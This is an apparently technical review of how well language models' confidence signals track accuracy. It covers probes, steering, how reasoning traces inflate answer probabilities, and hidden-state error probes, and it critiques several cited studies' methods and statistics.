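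It is also easy to read −0.63 as a correlation between confidence and accuracy, which it isn't. Nor can one compare it directly with the 0.04 from the probes, because the two methods measure different things. If one fits an ordinary least-squares probe to the same high and low labels, its weights $w$ and the difference of means $d$ are related by

$$d \propto \Sigma w$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The probe gives weight to features that help with prediction once it has taken the others into account. The difference of means includes everything that differs between the groups on average, and features that vary a lot dominate it.

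Suppose a hidden state has only two uncorrelated components, with variances of 9 and 1, and the probe weights are (1, 1) for accuracy and (−1, 1) for confidence. These weights are perpendicular, but the differences of means are proportional to (9, 1) and (−9, 1), which have a cosine of −0.98. If the confidence weights were (1, −1) instead, the probes would still be perpendicular, but the cosine between the differences of means would be +0.98. The differences of means can therefore be strongly aligned or strongly opposed when the probes are perpendicular. Miao and Ungar give no probe cosine for the joint prompt, so the probe directions may not have changed at all.

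The hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same for every sample of a question, and according to the appendix the joint prompt had no added notes, so any contrast between high and low ratings must come from differences between questions. The negative cosine therefore means that the questions the model rated highly under the joint prompt differed from the rest in roughly the opposite way to the questions it could solve.

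This could happen if solving the problem interferes with confidence, or if the base model's ratings followed a superficial feature that correlates with difficulty, such as problem length. The rate-only results would not show the same pattern if most of the variation in those ratings came from the added notes rather than the questions. The paper does not say whether this comparison used the notes.

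An opposition of this size should normally affect the ratings too. The model would tend to rate problems it fails higher than problems it solves, and the AUROC of its ratings would be below 0.5. Miao and Ungar do not report the AUROC or calibration error of ratings from the joint prompt. Their calibration results evaluate a method that steers ratings towards the probe's estimate, and do not compare the joint and rate-only prompts. They say in the abstract that reasoning makes miscalibration worse, but they do not measure this in the paper.

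### Steering and the effort hypothesis

Miao and Ungar mention one behavioural result in support of the effect, though they give no numbers. When they steered the model's stated confidence under the joint prompt, its accuracy fell, and it fell further the more they changed the confidence. They took this as a reason to elicit confidence in a separate run, so that steering could not affect the solution.

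The loss of accuracy could come from general disruption, even if confidence and accuracy have no special link. The steering vector is scaled to the average length of a hidden state at the layer where it is added, so at a strength of 0.75 it is three quarters as long as a typical hidden state. The paper's standard method adds this vector at every token the model generates, which under the joint prompt includes the whole solution. A vector that large could damage mathematical reasoning whatever its direction. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the loss is due to general disruption.

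If confidence and accuracy opposed each other in a way that affected the solution, steering confidence up should reduce accuracy, and steering it down should, if anything, help. The paper reports only that accuracy fell as the influence on confidence grew. If steering in either direction reduced accuracy, general disruption would be the better explanation.

Miao and Ungar suggest that the effect comes from training, which gives models extensive practice at solving problems but far less at assessing themselves. When a model has to do both, they propose, hard problems produce strong activity along directions that represent effort, and the part of the model that determines the rating treats this activity as a sign of engagement with the problem rather than difficulty. Confidence would then rise most on the questions the model is least able to solve.

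The paper presents this as a hypothesis and does not test it. It does not identify a direction for effort in the model's activations, show that activity along that direction is stronger on hard problems, or show that removing it would lower the ratings. The hypothesis predicts that more effort leads to higher stated confidence, which others can test.

### The measurement comes before the reasoning

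The main difficulty with the contamination claim is that Miao and Ungar read the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. A chain of thought therefore can't have caused the change they found there in the relation between the two directions.

The order of the tasks creates a second problem. The joint prompt tells the model to rate its confidence before solving the problem. If the model follows this order, the solution can't influence the rating. Even measuring the ratings themselves would then show only how the instruction to solve the problem later affects them. A base model may not follow the order reliably, but the paper doesn't report how often it did.

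One could defend the weaker claim that being told to solve a problem affects the model's confidence. The accuracy probe works at the end of the solve-only prompt, so by then the model has already computed something related to its chances of answering correctly. An instruction to solve the problem may cause the model to begin part of that work while it reads the prompt, and this could interfere with self-assessment. But this effect would also apply to a model that never writes any reasoning, and it would not show whether longer or better reasoning makes the problem worse.

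The two prompts also differ in what the model has to do next. The rate-only prompt ends with "Confidence:", so the hidden state at the colon leads directly to the rating, as in the patching experiments on Gemma 3 27B. The joint prompt ends with a template for the final answer, and at its last token the model has to start a response that will contain a rating and a solution. The confidence direction could therefore change between the prompts simply because the model is about to produce a number in only one of them.

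Changes in wording strongly affect small models' ratings in any case. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* covers five Qwen2.5 models, including the base model behind the contamination result. The models expressed confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with points for right answers and a penalty for wrong ones. If all three formats measured the same thing, their results should agree closely.

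| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and choice to answer | −0.07 |
| Label and choice to answer | 0.25 |

Almost nine in ten numerical ratings were 90 or higher, and in 27% of these cases the model chose to pass when it had the option. Base Qwen2.5-7B used almost only two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea", so the study excluded its verbal ratings from further analysis. If two ways of asking for confidence can produce almost unrelated ratings when neither asks for a solution, a change in the confidence direction between the rate-only and joint prompts is weak evidence that solving caused the change.

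The same study is also relevant to the accuracy direction. Its probes predicted whether a model's sampled answers to a question would disagree. A simple classifier using only the question's words often did about as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe became informative. For base Qwen2.5-7B on the easier MATH problems, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.83 at its best layer, compared with 0.70 for the word classifier. The model's hidden states therefore seem to contain something beyond surface features, but a good part of the signal is available from the wording alone. Miao and Ungar do not compare their accuracy probe with such a classifier.

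The 0.89 gap between the reported cosines overstates the difference at any single layer, because the two values come from different layers. The rate-only cosine reached its maximum of +0.26 at layer 21, while the joint cosine reached its minimum of −0.63 at layer 15. The change of sign is more robust, since the joint cosine was negative throughout while the rate-only cosine became positive.

These cosines all come from base Qwen2.5-7B. According to the abstract, accuracy and confidence are consistently separate across three models and four datasets, but the layer-by-layer results cover only this model. The paper reports no contamination result for Llama, Mistral or any of the instruction-tuned versions. People mostly use tuned models, whose ratings varied widely within the study. Without steering, the three tuned models' average ratings were between 88% and 94% in one experiment and between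 19% and 64% in another.

### Evidence from models that had already reasoned

Only one later study appears to test the effect by name. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave TriviaQA questions to several small models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The prompt asked for a confidence percentage after the answer, so the reasoning could influence the rating. On 409 questions, the reasoning model gave lower ratings when its trace was longer, with a rank correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after correcting for question difficulty.

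Cacioli describes this result as consistent with the contamination effect, but also with a simpler account in which hard questions need more tokens and receive lower ratings. Correcting for difficulty may not rule out the simpler account, because a question can be harder for one model than for others. The result also fits poorly with the effort hypothesis. If a long trace is a sign of effort and the model mistakes effort for engagement, longer traces should come with higher confidence, but here they came with lower. The study does not measure whether longer reasoning weakened the link between confidence and accuracy, so it is not a replication.

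Steering experiments on larger reasoning models provide a more useful comparison. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* also computes confidence vectors as differences of means, but uses hidden states from inside the reasoning trace, after the model has proposed an answer. The researchers added the vector from the middle of a trace onwards in Qwen 3 32B, Olmo 3 32B Think and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B. On average, raising confidence led to about four fewer answer proposals and shortened the response by about 1,300 tokens. Lowering it added nearly five proposals and about 2,500 tokens. Accuracy changed little.

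If reasoning made confidence and accuracy oppose each other in a way that affected the solution, raising confidence in these models should have lowered their accuracy. Steering from the middle of a trace is a weaker test of this, because between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, proposed repeatedly, so there was often little chance for steering to make the answer wrong. Steering from the first token of the reasoning is a stronger test, since the model still has to find the answer, and there too the traces became shorter while accuracy remained comparable. These models are more than four times the size of Qwen2.5-7B and were trained to reason at length, so the result doesn't rule out the effect in a small base model.

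## Why answer probabilities rise after reasoning

Miao and Ungar took their measurements before the model had written any reasoning. There is good evidence that the written reasoning itself affects another signal, the probability of the answer tokens. This probability rises after reasoning whether the answer is right or wrong, and Welch and colleagues attribute the rise to implicit answer conditioning. A trace normally reaches a conclusion before the model writes its final answer, so the answer tokens are then easy to predict from the text.

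If a reasoning trace ends with "so 12 apples are left", nearly every sensible continuation gives 12 as the answer, so a model that predicts text well should assign 12 a probability close to 1. This probability is a good forecast of the next token even if the trace contains an arithmetic mistake, and it is misleading only if someone reads it as the chance that the answer is correct. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a study of debates between language models, multiplies the probability of the answer token by 100 and calls the result implicit confidence, while noting that it depends on the preceding reasoning.

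### One trace and the sum over all traces

The probability that a reasoning model gives answer $a$ to question $q$ is a sum over every trace $r$ it might write:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes that trace, and the second is the probability of the answer given that trace. *Cycles of Thought* (Becker and Soatto, 2024) bases a confidence estimate on this formula, but replaces the first factor with a score for how well each explanation follows logically from the question. Running the model once and reading the answer-token probability gives $P(a \mid q, r)$ for a single trace. This number doesn't account for how likely the model was to write a different trace and reach a different answer.

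Suppose a question has two options, and six of every ten traces conclude A while four conclude B. After each trace, the model gives 0.98 to the trace's own conclusion and 0.02 to the other option. Then

$$P(A \mid q) = 0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.596$$

In a single run, the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to whichever answer it reaches. If A is correct, the model gets the question wrong about four times in ten, and it assigns the same probability to its wrong answers as to its right ones. Agreement across these ten traces is 0.6, almost the same as the value for the whole process.

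The average probability of A over all traces is still 0.596. A single run gives a higher probability because the trace both determines which answer is scored and contains the text that makes that answer likely.

The entropy of the answer also falls, from 0.67 nats over the whole process to 0.10 once the trace is fixed, so most of the uncertainty is about which trace the model will write. Some of this uncertainty can be measured in the trace itself. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) averages a measure of how concentrated the token probabilities are over the whole trace, and finds that this average separates correct traces from incorrect ones, though it has limitations. However, Becker and Soatto found that an explanation's average log probability did not always match the correctness of the answer it supported.

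The formula does not give the probability of A when the model answers immediately, because a direct answer has no trace. That probability could be higher or lower than 0.596. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether reasoning raises answer probabilities compared with direct answers, and whether it makes them less informative.

### What agreement adds, and when it fails

Without reasoning, agreement among samples adds little information beyond the answer probability. All the samples come from the same distribution over answers, so their agreement is a noisy estimate of a probability that can be read directly. With reasoning, each sample has its own trace, and agreement estimates the answer's total probability across all possible traces. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.15 for ten samples when the true value is 0.6.

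Sampling several traces reveals disagreement only if one compares the answers with each other instead of scoring each one separately. Monte Carlo sequence entropy, one of the measures in Welch and colleagues' study, averages the negative log probability of each sampled answer given its own trace. In the example, every term is $-\ln 0.98 \approx 0.02$, which looks like near certainty even though the answers are split six to four.

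Agreement between traces is a misleading sign of correctness when they share a mistake. If all ten contain the same misreading of the question, agreement can be 1 even though the answer is wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors on trivia and science questions. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original. They then tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. In four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, it distinguished other errors from right answers with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. For self-consistent errors the range was 0.36 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

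That failure follows largely from the definition, since self-consistent errors are those on which the samples agree. Their persistence in larger models is more informative. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion. As size increased, errors that varied between samples became much less common, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. The questions mostly test knowledge, and the share may be different on problems that need long reasoning.

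### Measurements on vision-language models

Welch and colleagues ran four instruction-tuned vision-language models (Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B) with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The questions came from OK-VQA, which covers photographs and requires outside knowledge; MathVista, which has mathematical problems with images; MMMU-Pro-Vision, which has expert-level questions; and Oxford-IIIT Pet, which involves identifying the breed of a cat or dog. Oxford-IIIT Pet served as a control because reasoning helps little with it. The researchers computed probabilities over the final answer, excluding the reasoning trace, and measured agreement over ten samples.

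The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy and PRR (0 for a random ranking, 1 for a perfect one), first without reasoning and then with it.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | PRR of answer probability | PRR of "yes" probability | PRR of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3 → 76.2 | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9 → 52.1 | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
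| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1 → 46.0 | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| MathVista | 63.6 → 70.4 | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.473 → 0.557 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

The answer probability became less informative on all four datasets, including the two where reasoning made the model more accurate. Agreement improved on three of them, and its PRR almost doubled on MathVista.

The other models show much the same pattern. With reasoning, the PRR of the answer probability fell in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. Agreement improved in 12, and the four exceptions were all on pet breeds. The answer probability ranked answers better than agreement in all 16 cases without reasoning, but agreement was better in 15 with reasoning. This reversal is expected from the sum over traces, because agreement only measures something new once the samples have different traces.

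Agreement was not always the best signal after reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-32B on MathVista, the probability the model gave to "yes" when judging its own answer had a PRR of 0.711, compared with 0.501 for agreement. Unlike the answer probability, this probability did not rise systematically with reasoning, but its quality as a signal varied a lot between models and datasets.

Calibration changed in the same direction as ranking. Reasoning increased the ECE of the answer probability in 13 of the 16 comparisons, including from 0.047 to 0.200 for InternVL3-9B on MathVista. The ECE of agreement fell in all 16, but on MMMU-Pro-Vision it was still between 0.28 and 0.54. Agreement was therefore still a poor estimate of accuracy on the hardest questions, which would happen if the answers shared the same mistakes.

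Welch and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, answering directly, with a version trained to reason. On MathVista, accuracy was 63.6% for the instruction-tuned model and 80.3% for the reasoning model. The PRR of the answer probability fell from 0.432 to 0.011, while agreement reached 0.767. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, the answer probability's PRR fell much less, from 0.450 to 0.357. Monte Carlo sequence entropy improved there, from 0.447 to 0.556, and ranked answers better than agreement, which scored 0.455. Implicit answer conditioning does not explain that exception. The two models also differ in their training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasoning text.

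### How the probability climbs during a trace

If the trace makes the answer predictable, the answer's probability should rise while the model is still reasoning. Welch and colleagues tested this on MathVista with Qwen3-VL-8B. They cut the model's traces off at each token, added the tag that opens the final answer, and measured the probability of the answer the model later gave. That probability rose along the trace at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

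*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar rise in a text model, R1-14B, for answers that researchers had planted through misleading context. In traces that ended with the planted answer, its probability typically passed 0.5 about a third of the way through when the context contained misleading evidence, and about 70% of the way through when the context suggested the answer itself. The study had no matching traces without misleading context, so part of the later rise could be the normal increase as a model nears its conclusion.

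In Welch and colleagues' data, answer probability was also higher when the trace mentioned the final answer more often, even among wrong answers alone. Agreement and the probability of "yes" were almost unrelated to the number of mentions. The researchers also asked Qwen3-VL-8B to reason and answer repeatedly in the same conversation on 200 MathVista questions. From the second round on, the probability of the answer was close to 1, but the model did not become more accurate.

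Welch and colleagues compared answers of the same correctness across questions and found that longer traces went with lower confidence on every signal. They conclude that trace length does not drive the inflation. The result does rule out a simple rule that more text means more confidence, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length within a single question, because a hard question can lead to both a long trace and a low answer probability. On any one question, the probability did tend to rise as the trace went on. Both findings make sense if the probability depends on how close the text has come to a conclusion and hard questions take longer to reach one.

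Welch and colleagues treat a similar average rise for right and wrong answers as the signature of implicit answer conditioning:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta s \mid \text{right}] \approx \mathbb{E}[\Delta s \mid \text{wrong}]$$

Here $\Delta s$ is the change in the answer's confidence score due to the trace. Raising every score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, so an equal rise cannot by itself explain the poorer ranking. It probably matters that scores cannot exceed 1. If one answer starts at 0.6 and another at 0.9, and both end up near 0.99, the difference between them almost disappears. The small differences that remain can then depend on things like how often the trace repeats its answer, which have little to do with whether the answer is right.

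### The same pattern in text models

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave the more than 15,000 questions of MMLU to seven language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model answered once directly and once after at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning raised the probability of the chosen option in every model, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. A ceiling on probability would produce this difference, because wrong answers start lower and have more room to rise.

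The answer probability still carried some information about correctness after reasoning. Fu and colleagues show one case in which coherent but mistaken reasoning led to a wrong option with a probability of 94%, whereas correct reasoning usually gave more than 99%. They selected this example, but it is consistent with the PRR values for vision-language models, most of which fell but stayed above zero.

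In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how well the probabilities of multiple-choice options separate right from wrong answers. The model first wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning. The researchers then added a question asking for the final option and rescaled the probabilities of the option tokens to sum to one. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with direct answers and with a standard step-by-step prompt.

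| Questions | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.5 → 97.7 | 24.0 → 6.6 | 86.0 → 77.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.2 → 95.0 | 26.3 → 13.5 | 79.8 → 74.7 |
| MMLU | 80.8 → 91.6 | 46.9 → 21.4 | 80.0 → 76.1 |

The AUROC values are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the entropies also appear to be multiplied by 100, since four options allow at most 2 bits. The model became more accurate and much more certain, but its certainty became less useful for identifying wrong answers. AUROC also fell on all three datasets for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. After reasoning on ARC-Challenge, this model had lower entropy than Llama (4.9 against 6.6) but made more mistakes, with an accuracy of 87.9%.

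The MMLU result is more reliable than the ARC-Challenge result because it includes more than a thousand wrong answers. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so an accuracy of 97.7% leaves only about 27 wrong answers. An AUROC based on so few errors has a standard error of roughly five points.

In their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues tested eight methods for detecting hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, on four models with three reasoning prompts and two ways of judging correctness. They used three sets of factual questions and one set of news summaries. The table shows how often a method's AUROC was lower with a reasoning prompt than without one.

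| Detector | What it uses | Comparisons with lower AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Certainty | The model's stated confidence | 42 of 54 (78%) |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | The model's own check of an answer against other samples | 68 of 96 (71%) |
| Sharpness | Concentration of hidden activations over earlier tokens | 68 of 96 (71%) |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 64 of 96 (67%) |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Contradictions between samples | 56 of 96 (58%) |
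| LLM-Check, hidden score | Hidden states for one response | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| EigenScore | Differences in meaning between samples, measured in the model's internal representations | 48 of 96 (50%) |
| LLM-Check, attention score | Attention within one response | 41 of 96 (43%) |

AUROC fell in 440 comparisons in total. Cheng and colleagues give this as a share of 768, but their tables contain results for only 726, because they report no Verbalized Certainty for the DeepSeek model or for the news summaries. AUROC therefore fell in about 61% of the comparisons with reported results.

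They conclude that reasoning harms self-evaluation most and that detectors based on consistency between samples are more robust. The counts clearly support the conclusion about self-evaluation. In one of their examples, a model gave a wrong answer about Walter Matthau's first film. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0 after it wrote that it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia.

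The support for consistency is weaker. With reasoning, EigenScore did worse in 50% of comparisons and SelfCheckGPT-NLI in 58%. If reasoning had no systematic effect, we would expect declines in about half of comparisons. This shows some robustness, but it falls well short of the improvement Welch and colleagues found for agreement. The attention score, which uses a single response, declined in fewer comparisons than either. SelfCheckGPT-NLI also did worse in all 12 comparisons on TriviaQA when the researchers judged correctness by matching text. For the DeepSeek model with the standard reasoning prompt, its AUROC there fell from 0.71 to 0.54.

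These detectors compare whole responses, which can differ in wording or detail while giving the same answer, whereas a majority vote compares only short answers. Reasoning may also be less likely to produce informative disagreement in factual recall than in mathematics. The case for relying on agreement is strongest when a problem has a short, well-defined answer and different reasoning traces can go wrong in different ways.

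### Harder errors or a weaker signal?

AUROC can also fall because reasoning corrects the errors that were easy to detect. Suppose a model makes 20 errors, and its confidence signal scores 15 of them below every right answer but separates the other five from right answers no better than chance. AUROC is then (15 × 1 + 5 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.875. If reasoning corrects the 15 easy errors and the corrected answers score like the other right answers, AUROC drops to 0.5, although the signal is no worse at detecting the five remaining errors.

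This could account for the entire drop in AUROC in Cheng and colleagues' ARC-Challenge result. Llama made about 111 errors before reasoning and about 27 after it. Suppose for simplicity that these 27 were among the original errors and were as hard to detect before reasoning as after it, with an AUROC of 0.77. The 84 corrected errors would then need an average AUROC of only 0.89 to give the original value of 0.86. It would not be surprising if the errors that reasoning corrects were that much easier to detect. The fall in entropy still shows that the model became more certain, but the fall in AUROC does not show that its probabilities became less informative about the same answers.

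The explanation is less likely for two of Welch and colleagues' datasets, pet breeds and OK-VQA. With reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell slightly on both, so it made no fewer errors overall, yet the PRR of its answer probability fell by more than half. Reasoning could still have replaced easy errors with at least as many harder ones.

On MathVista, accuracy rose after reasoning, but the PRR of the answer probability fell by about half. For the same answers, the PRR of the probability of "yes" rose from 0.473 to 0.557. If the remaining errors were harder to detect by any means, both PRRs should have fallen. However, the model also reasoned about its confidence before it replied "yes" or "no", which may have helped it find errors that the answer probability did not reveal.

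Fu and colleagues kept the answers constant in a different way, by looking only at questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. ECE still rose in all seven models, for example from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o. A change in the errors cannot explain this increase, because both conditions contained the same right and wrong answers. But they report no ranking measure for these questions, so the result does not show whether the probabilities lost information or only shifted in level.

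Welch and colleagues tested the ranking directly with a masking experiment. They replaced every exact mention of the final answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's existing traces with a mask symbol, then recomputed the probability of that answer. The questions and answers stayed the same, so the errors were identical with and without the mask. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens. They used only questions whose trace mentioned the answer, 3,900 of them in OK-VQA.

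| Condition | PRR of answer probability, OK-VQA | PRR of answer probability, MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Reasoning, answer mentions masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Reasoning, random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking mentions of the answer in the trace raised PRR from 0.141 to 0.475, recovering about 94% of the loss. Easier errors can't explain this increase, so the mentions must have obscured information about which answers were wrong. Masking random tokens also raised PRR, but by much less.

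The control is imperfect because a random token is often an unimportant word such as "the", while an answer mention usually carries the main point of a sentence. Masking other informative words would be a stricter comparison. The OK-VQA traces are also short, averaging about 49 tokens. With the answer masked, little reasoning may remain, so the model may score the answer almost as it would without a trace. That would explain why the PRR came so close to its value for direct answers. The result would still be evidence that the conclusion in the text raises the answer's probability, but it would not show that a model can keep the benefits of a long trace while its answer probability stays informative.

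Masking recovered only about a fifth of the loss on MathVista. An arithmetic trace can determine the answer even when the answer is masked, since a reader who sees "7 + 5 =" can work out the hidden 12. Welch and colleagues also point out that masking may remove tokens the solution depends on, which would explain why random masking made the ranking worse on MathVista. Masking the answer produced only a small increase, from 0.115 to 0.200, but the gain is larger when measured against random masking.

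MathVista is also where a change in the errors is most plausible, since reasoning raised accuracy there from 62.9% to 72.9% in this experiment. On OK-VQA, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 57.7%, so reasoning removed no errors overall, and masking accounts for nearly all of the loss. On MathVista, most of the loss could come from answers that the trace implies without stating, from harder errors, or from both.

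## Whether hidden states still register errors during reasoning

Once a reasoning trace states its conclusion, the probability of the answer tokens predicts less well whether the answer is right. The hidden states might lose this information too, leaving the model with nothing accurate to report, or they might keep it while the outputs stop reflecting it. Researchers study this by training probes on hidden states from within a trace or from its end. Several of these probes predict correctness well, but much of what they detect seems to be the difficulty of the question, which a model can represent without detecting any mistake.

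### A probe for wrong reasoning traces

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that models keep information about their errors without reporting it. The researchers had nine models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, solve 100 problems from the MATH benchmark step by step, once each and at temperature zero. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each solution and trained a linear probe to predict whether the final answer was wrong. For five of the models, they also tested the probe on 200 new problems, where its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

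Qwen2.5-3B gave the best result. The table compares the probe with other signals from the same model on the 200 new problems.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.823 |
| P(True) | 0.721 |
| Log probability of the response | 0.676 |
| Stated confidence | 0.674 |

When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model averaged 4.87 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. For 65% of the wrong solutions, it gave a rating of at least 4 while the probe estimated a more than 50% chance of error. The ratings were far too high, but they still distinguished right from wrong solutions well above chance, with an AUROC of 0.674. The probe probably did better than the ratings partly because it was trained on labelled solutions.

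Some of the reported values are too optimistic. Yuan and colleagues chose the best layer for each model by cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, then reported that layer's cross-validation score. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this AUROC was 0.918, but it was only 0.724 on new problems. The values of 0.956 and 0.977 for the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models come from cross-validation alone.

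The accuracy figures raise another doubt, because Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the problems while the 3B model solved 53%. The paper lists a 512-token limit for chains of thought, so many of the larger model's solutions may have stopped before reaching an answer. If these counted as wrong, a probe at the last token could identify them just by detecting that the text breaks off. Yuan and colleagues do not report how many solutions reached the limit.

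### Mistakes or hard problems?

A model fails more often on hard problems than on easy ones, so a probe that detects only difficulty can still rank right answers above wrong ones. The probe in this study could easily learn difficulty because its training data include only one solution per problem, never both a right and a wrong one.

To check for this, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and looked at the problems with both right and wrong solutions. They measured how much higher the probe's error score was for the wrong ones using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, $d$ can be converted to an AUROC:

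$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The last column of the table gives this formula's values for the published values of $d$.

| Model | AUROC across problems | Problems with mixed results | $d$ | Approximate AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.956 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.737 | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
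| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.811 | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.762 (cross-validated) | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.852 | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, most of the probe's advantage disappears when it has to compare solutions to the same problem. The remaining advantage suggests that the hidden states of three of the models carry some information about the particular solution. The evidence is weak for the 14B model, whose $d$ is 0.13 in the paper's table but falls outside the range of 0.55 to 0.83 given in the text. For the reasoning model, the difference was in the wrong direction and not significant ($p = 0.447$). This result, from only 14 problems, does not rule out an error signal, but there is no evidence that the model's AUROC of 0.852 reflects anything besides problem difficulty.

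Difficulty is also the simplest explanation for the paper's most striking result, that a probe on Qwen2.5-3B can predict failure after the first step with an AUROC of 0.79. Yuan and colleagues describe this as 98% of the performance on the full trace, based on a full-trace AUROC of 0.80 on a set of 89 traces. Elsewhere they report 0.95 for the same model and token position, and they do not explain the difference. The first step often contains no mistake yet, so the probe must be forecasting failure, which Miao and Ungar's probe could do from the prompt alone.

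For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's scores differed most between right and wrong traces at the first step. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace, which is closer to what we would expect if the signal responded to mistakes as they occur.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tested early signals with stricter controls. Using an analysis fixed in advance, it examined whether summary features of a model's internal dynamics could predict success on new problems better than difficulty alone. It found no detectable improvement, nor did a later search over windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens. It also closely reconstructed an earlier positive result and found that prediction fell to chance among attempts at the same problem. The summary features may have missed information that a probe on the full hidden state would find.

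*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows that even comparing responses to the same question can mislead. The study uses a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly, and trains a probe on the states after 48 tokens of a response. In 237 pairs of right and wrong responses to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher 71% of the time. A classifier given only the words in those 48 tokens did so 76% of the time. The probe succeeded in 76% of the pairs in which the wrong response stated its answer first, but in only 52% of the others. It seems to have detected how soon a response would state its answer, which happened to correlate with being wrong.

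### Probing answers and steps along the way

Reasoning models often propose several answers before settling on one, so researchers can look for an error signal at several points in a trace. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, divided the traces of six open-weight reasoning models into chunks that each ended with a proposed answer. They used another language model to label each answer correct or incorrect, then trained a small network, often a purely linear one, to predict the label from the hidden state at the end of the chunk. On mathematics, AUROC was generally around 0.8 or higher, and it exceeded 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME competition problems. ECE was at most 0.14 when training and test questions came from the same dataset.

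The signal became stronger as the model approached an answer. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, probe accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk and 74% just before the end, with a peak of 79%. About 77% of the proposed answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would be nearly as accurate as the probe at its peak. AUROC, which does not depend on this proportion, was 0.84.

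In these results, probes do better as the trace goes on, which counts against the idea that reasoning erases the correctness signal. Zhang and colleagues also found a weaker signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, than in the reasoning model based on Llama-3.1-8B. The two models had different training and produced different solutions, so this comparison cannot show how a trace changes the signal for a fixed answer.

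It is also unclear how much of the probe's signal reflects problem difficulty, because Zhang and colleagues pool chunks from different problems. Their most practical result, on early stopping, has the same ambiguity. They stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B as soon as the probe's score for a proposed answer reached 0.85, which saved about 24% of the tokens and left accuracy almost unchanged at 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave accuracy up to 5 points lower for the same number of tokens. But a rule that stopped early on easy problems and late on hard ones would also beat a fixed cutoff, even if it could not tell a right answer from a wrong one on the same problem.

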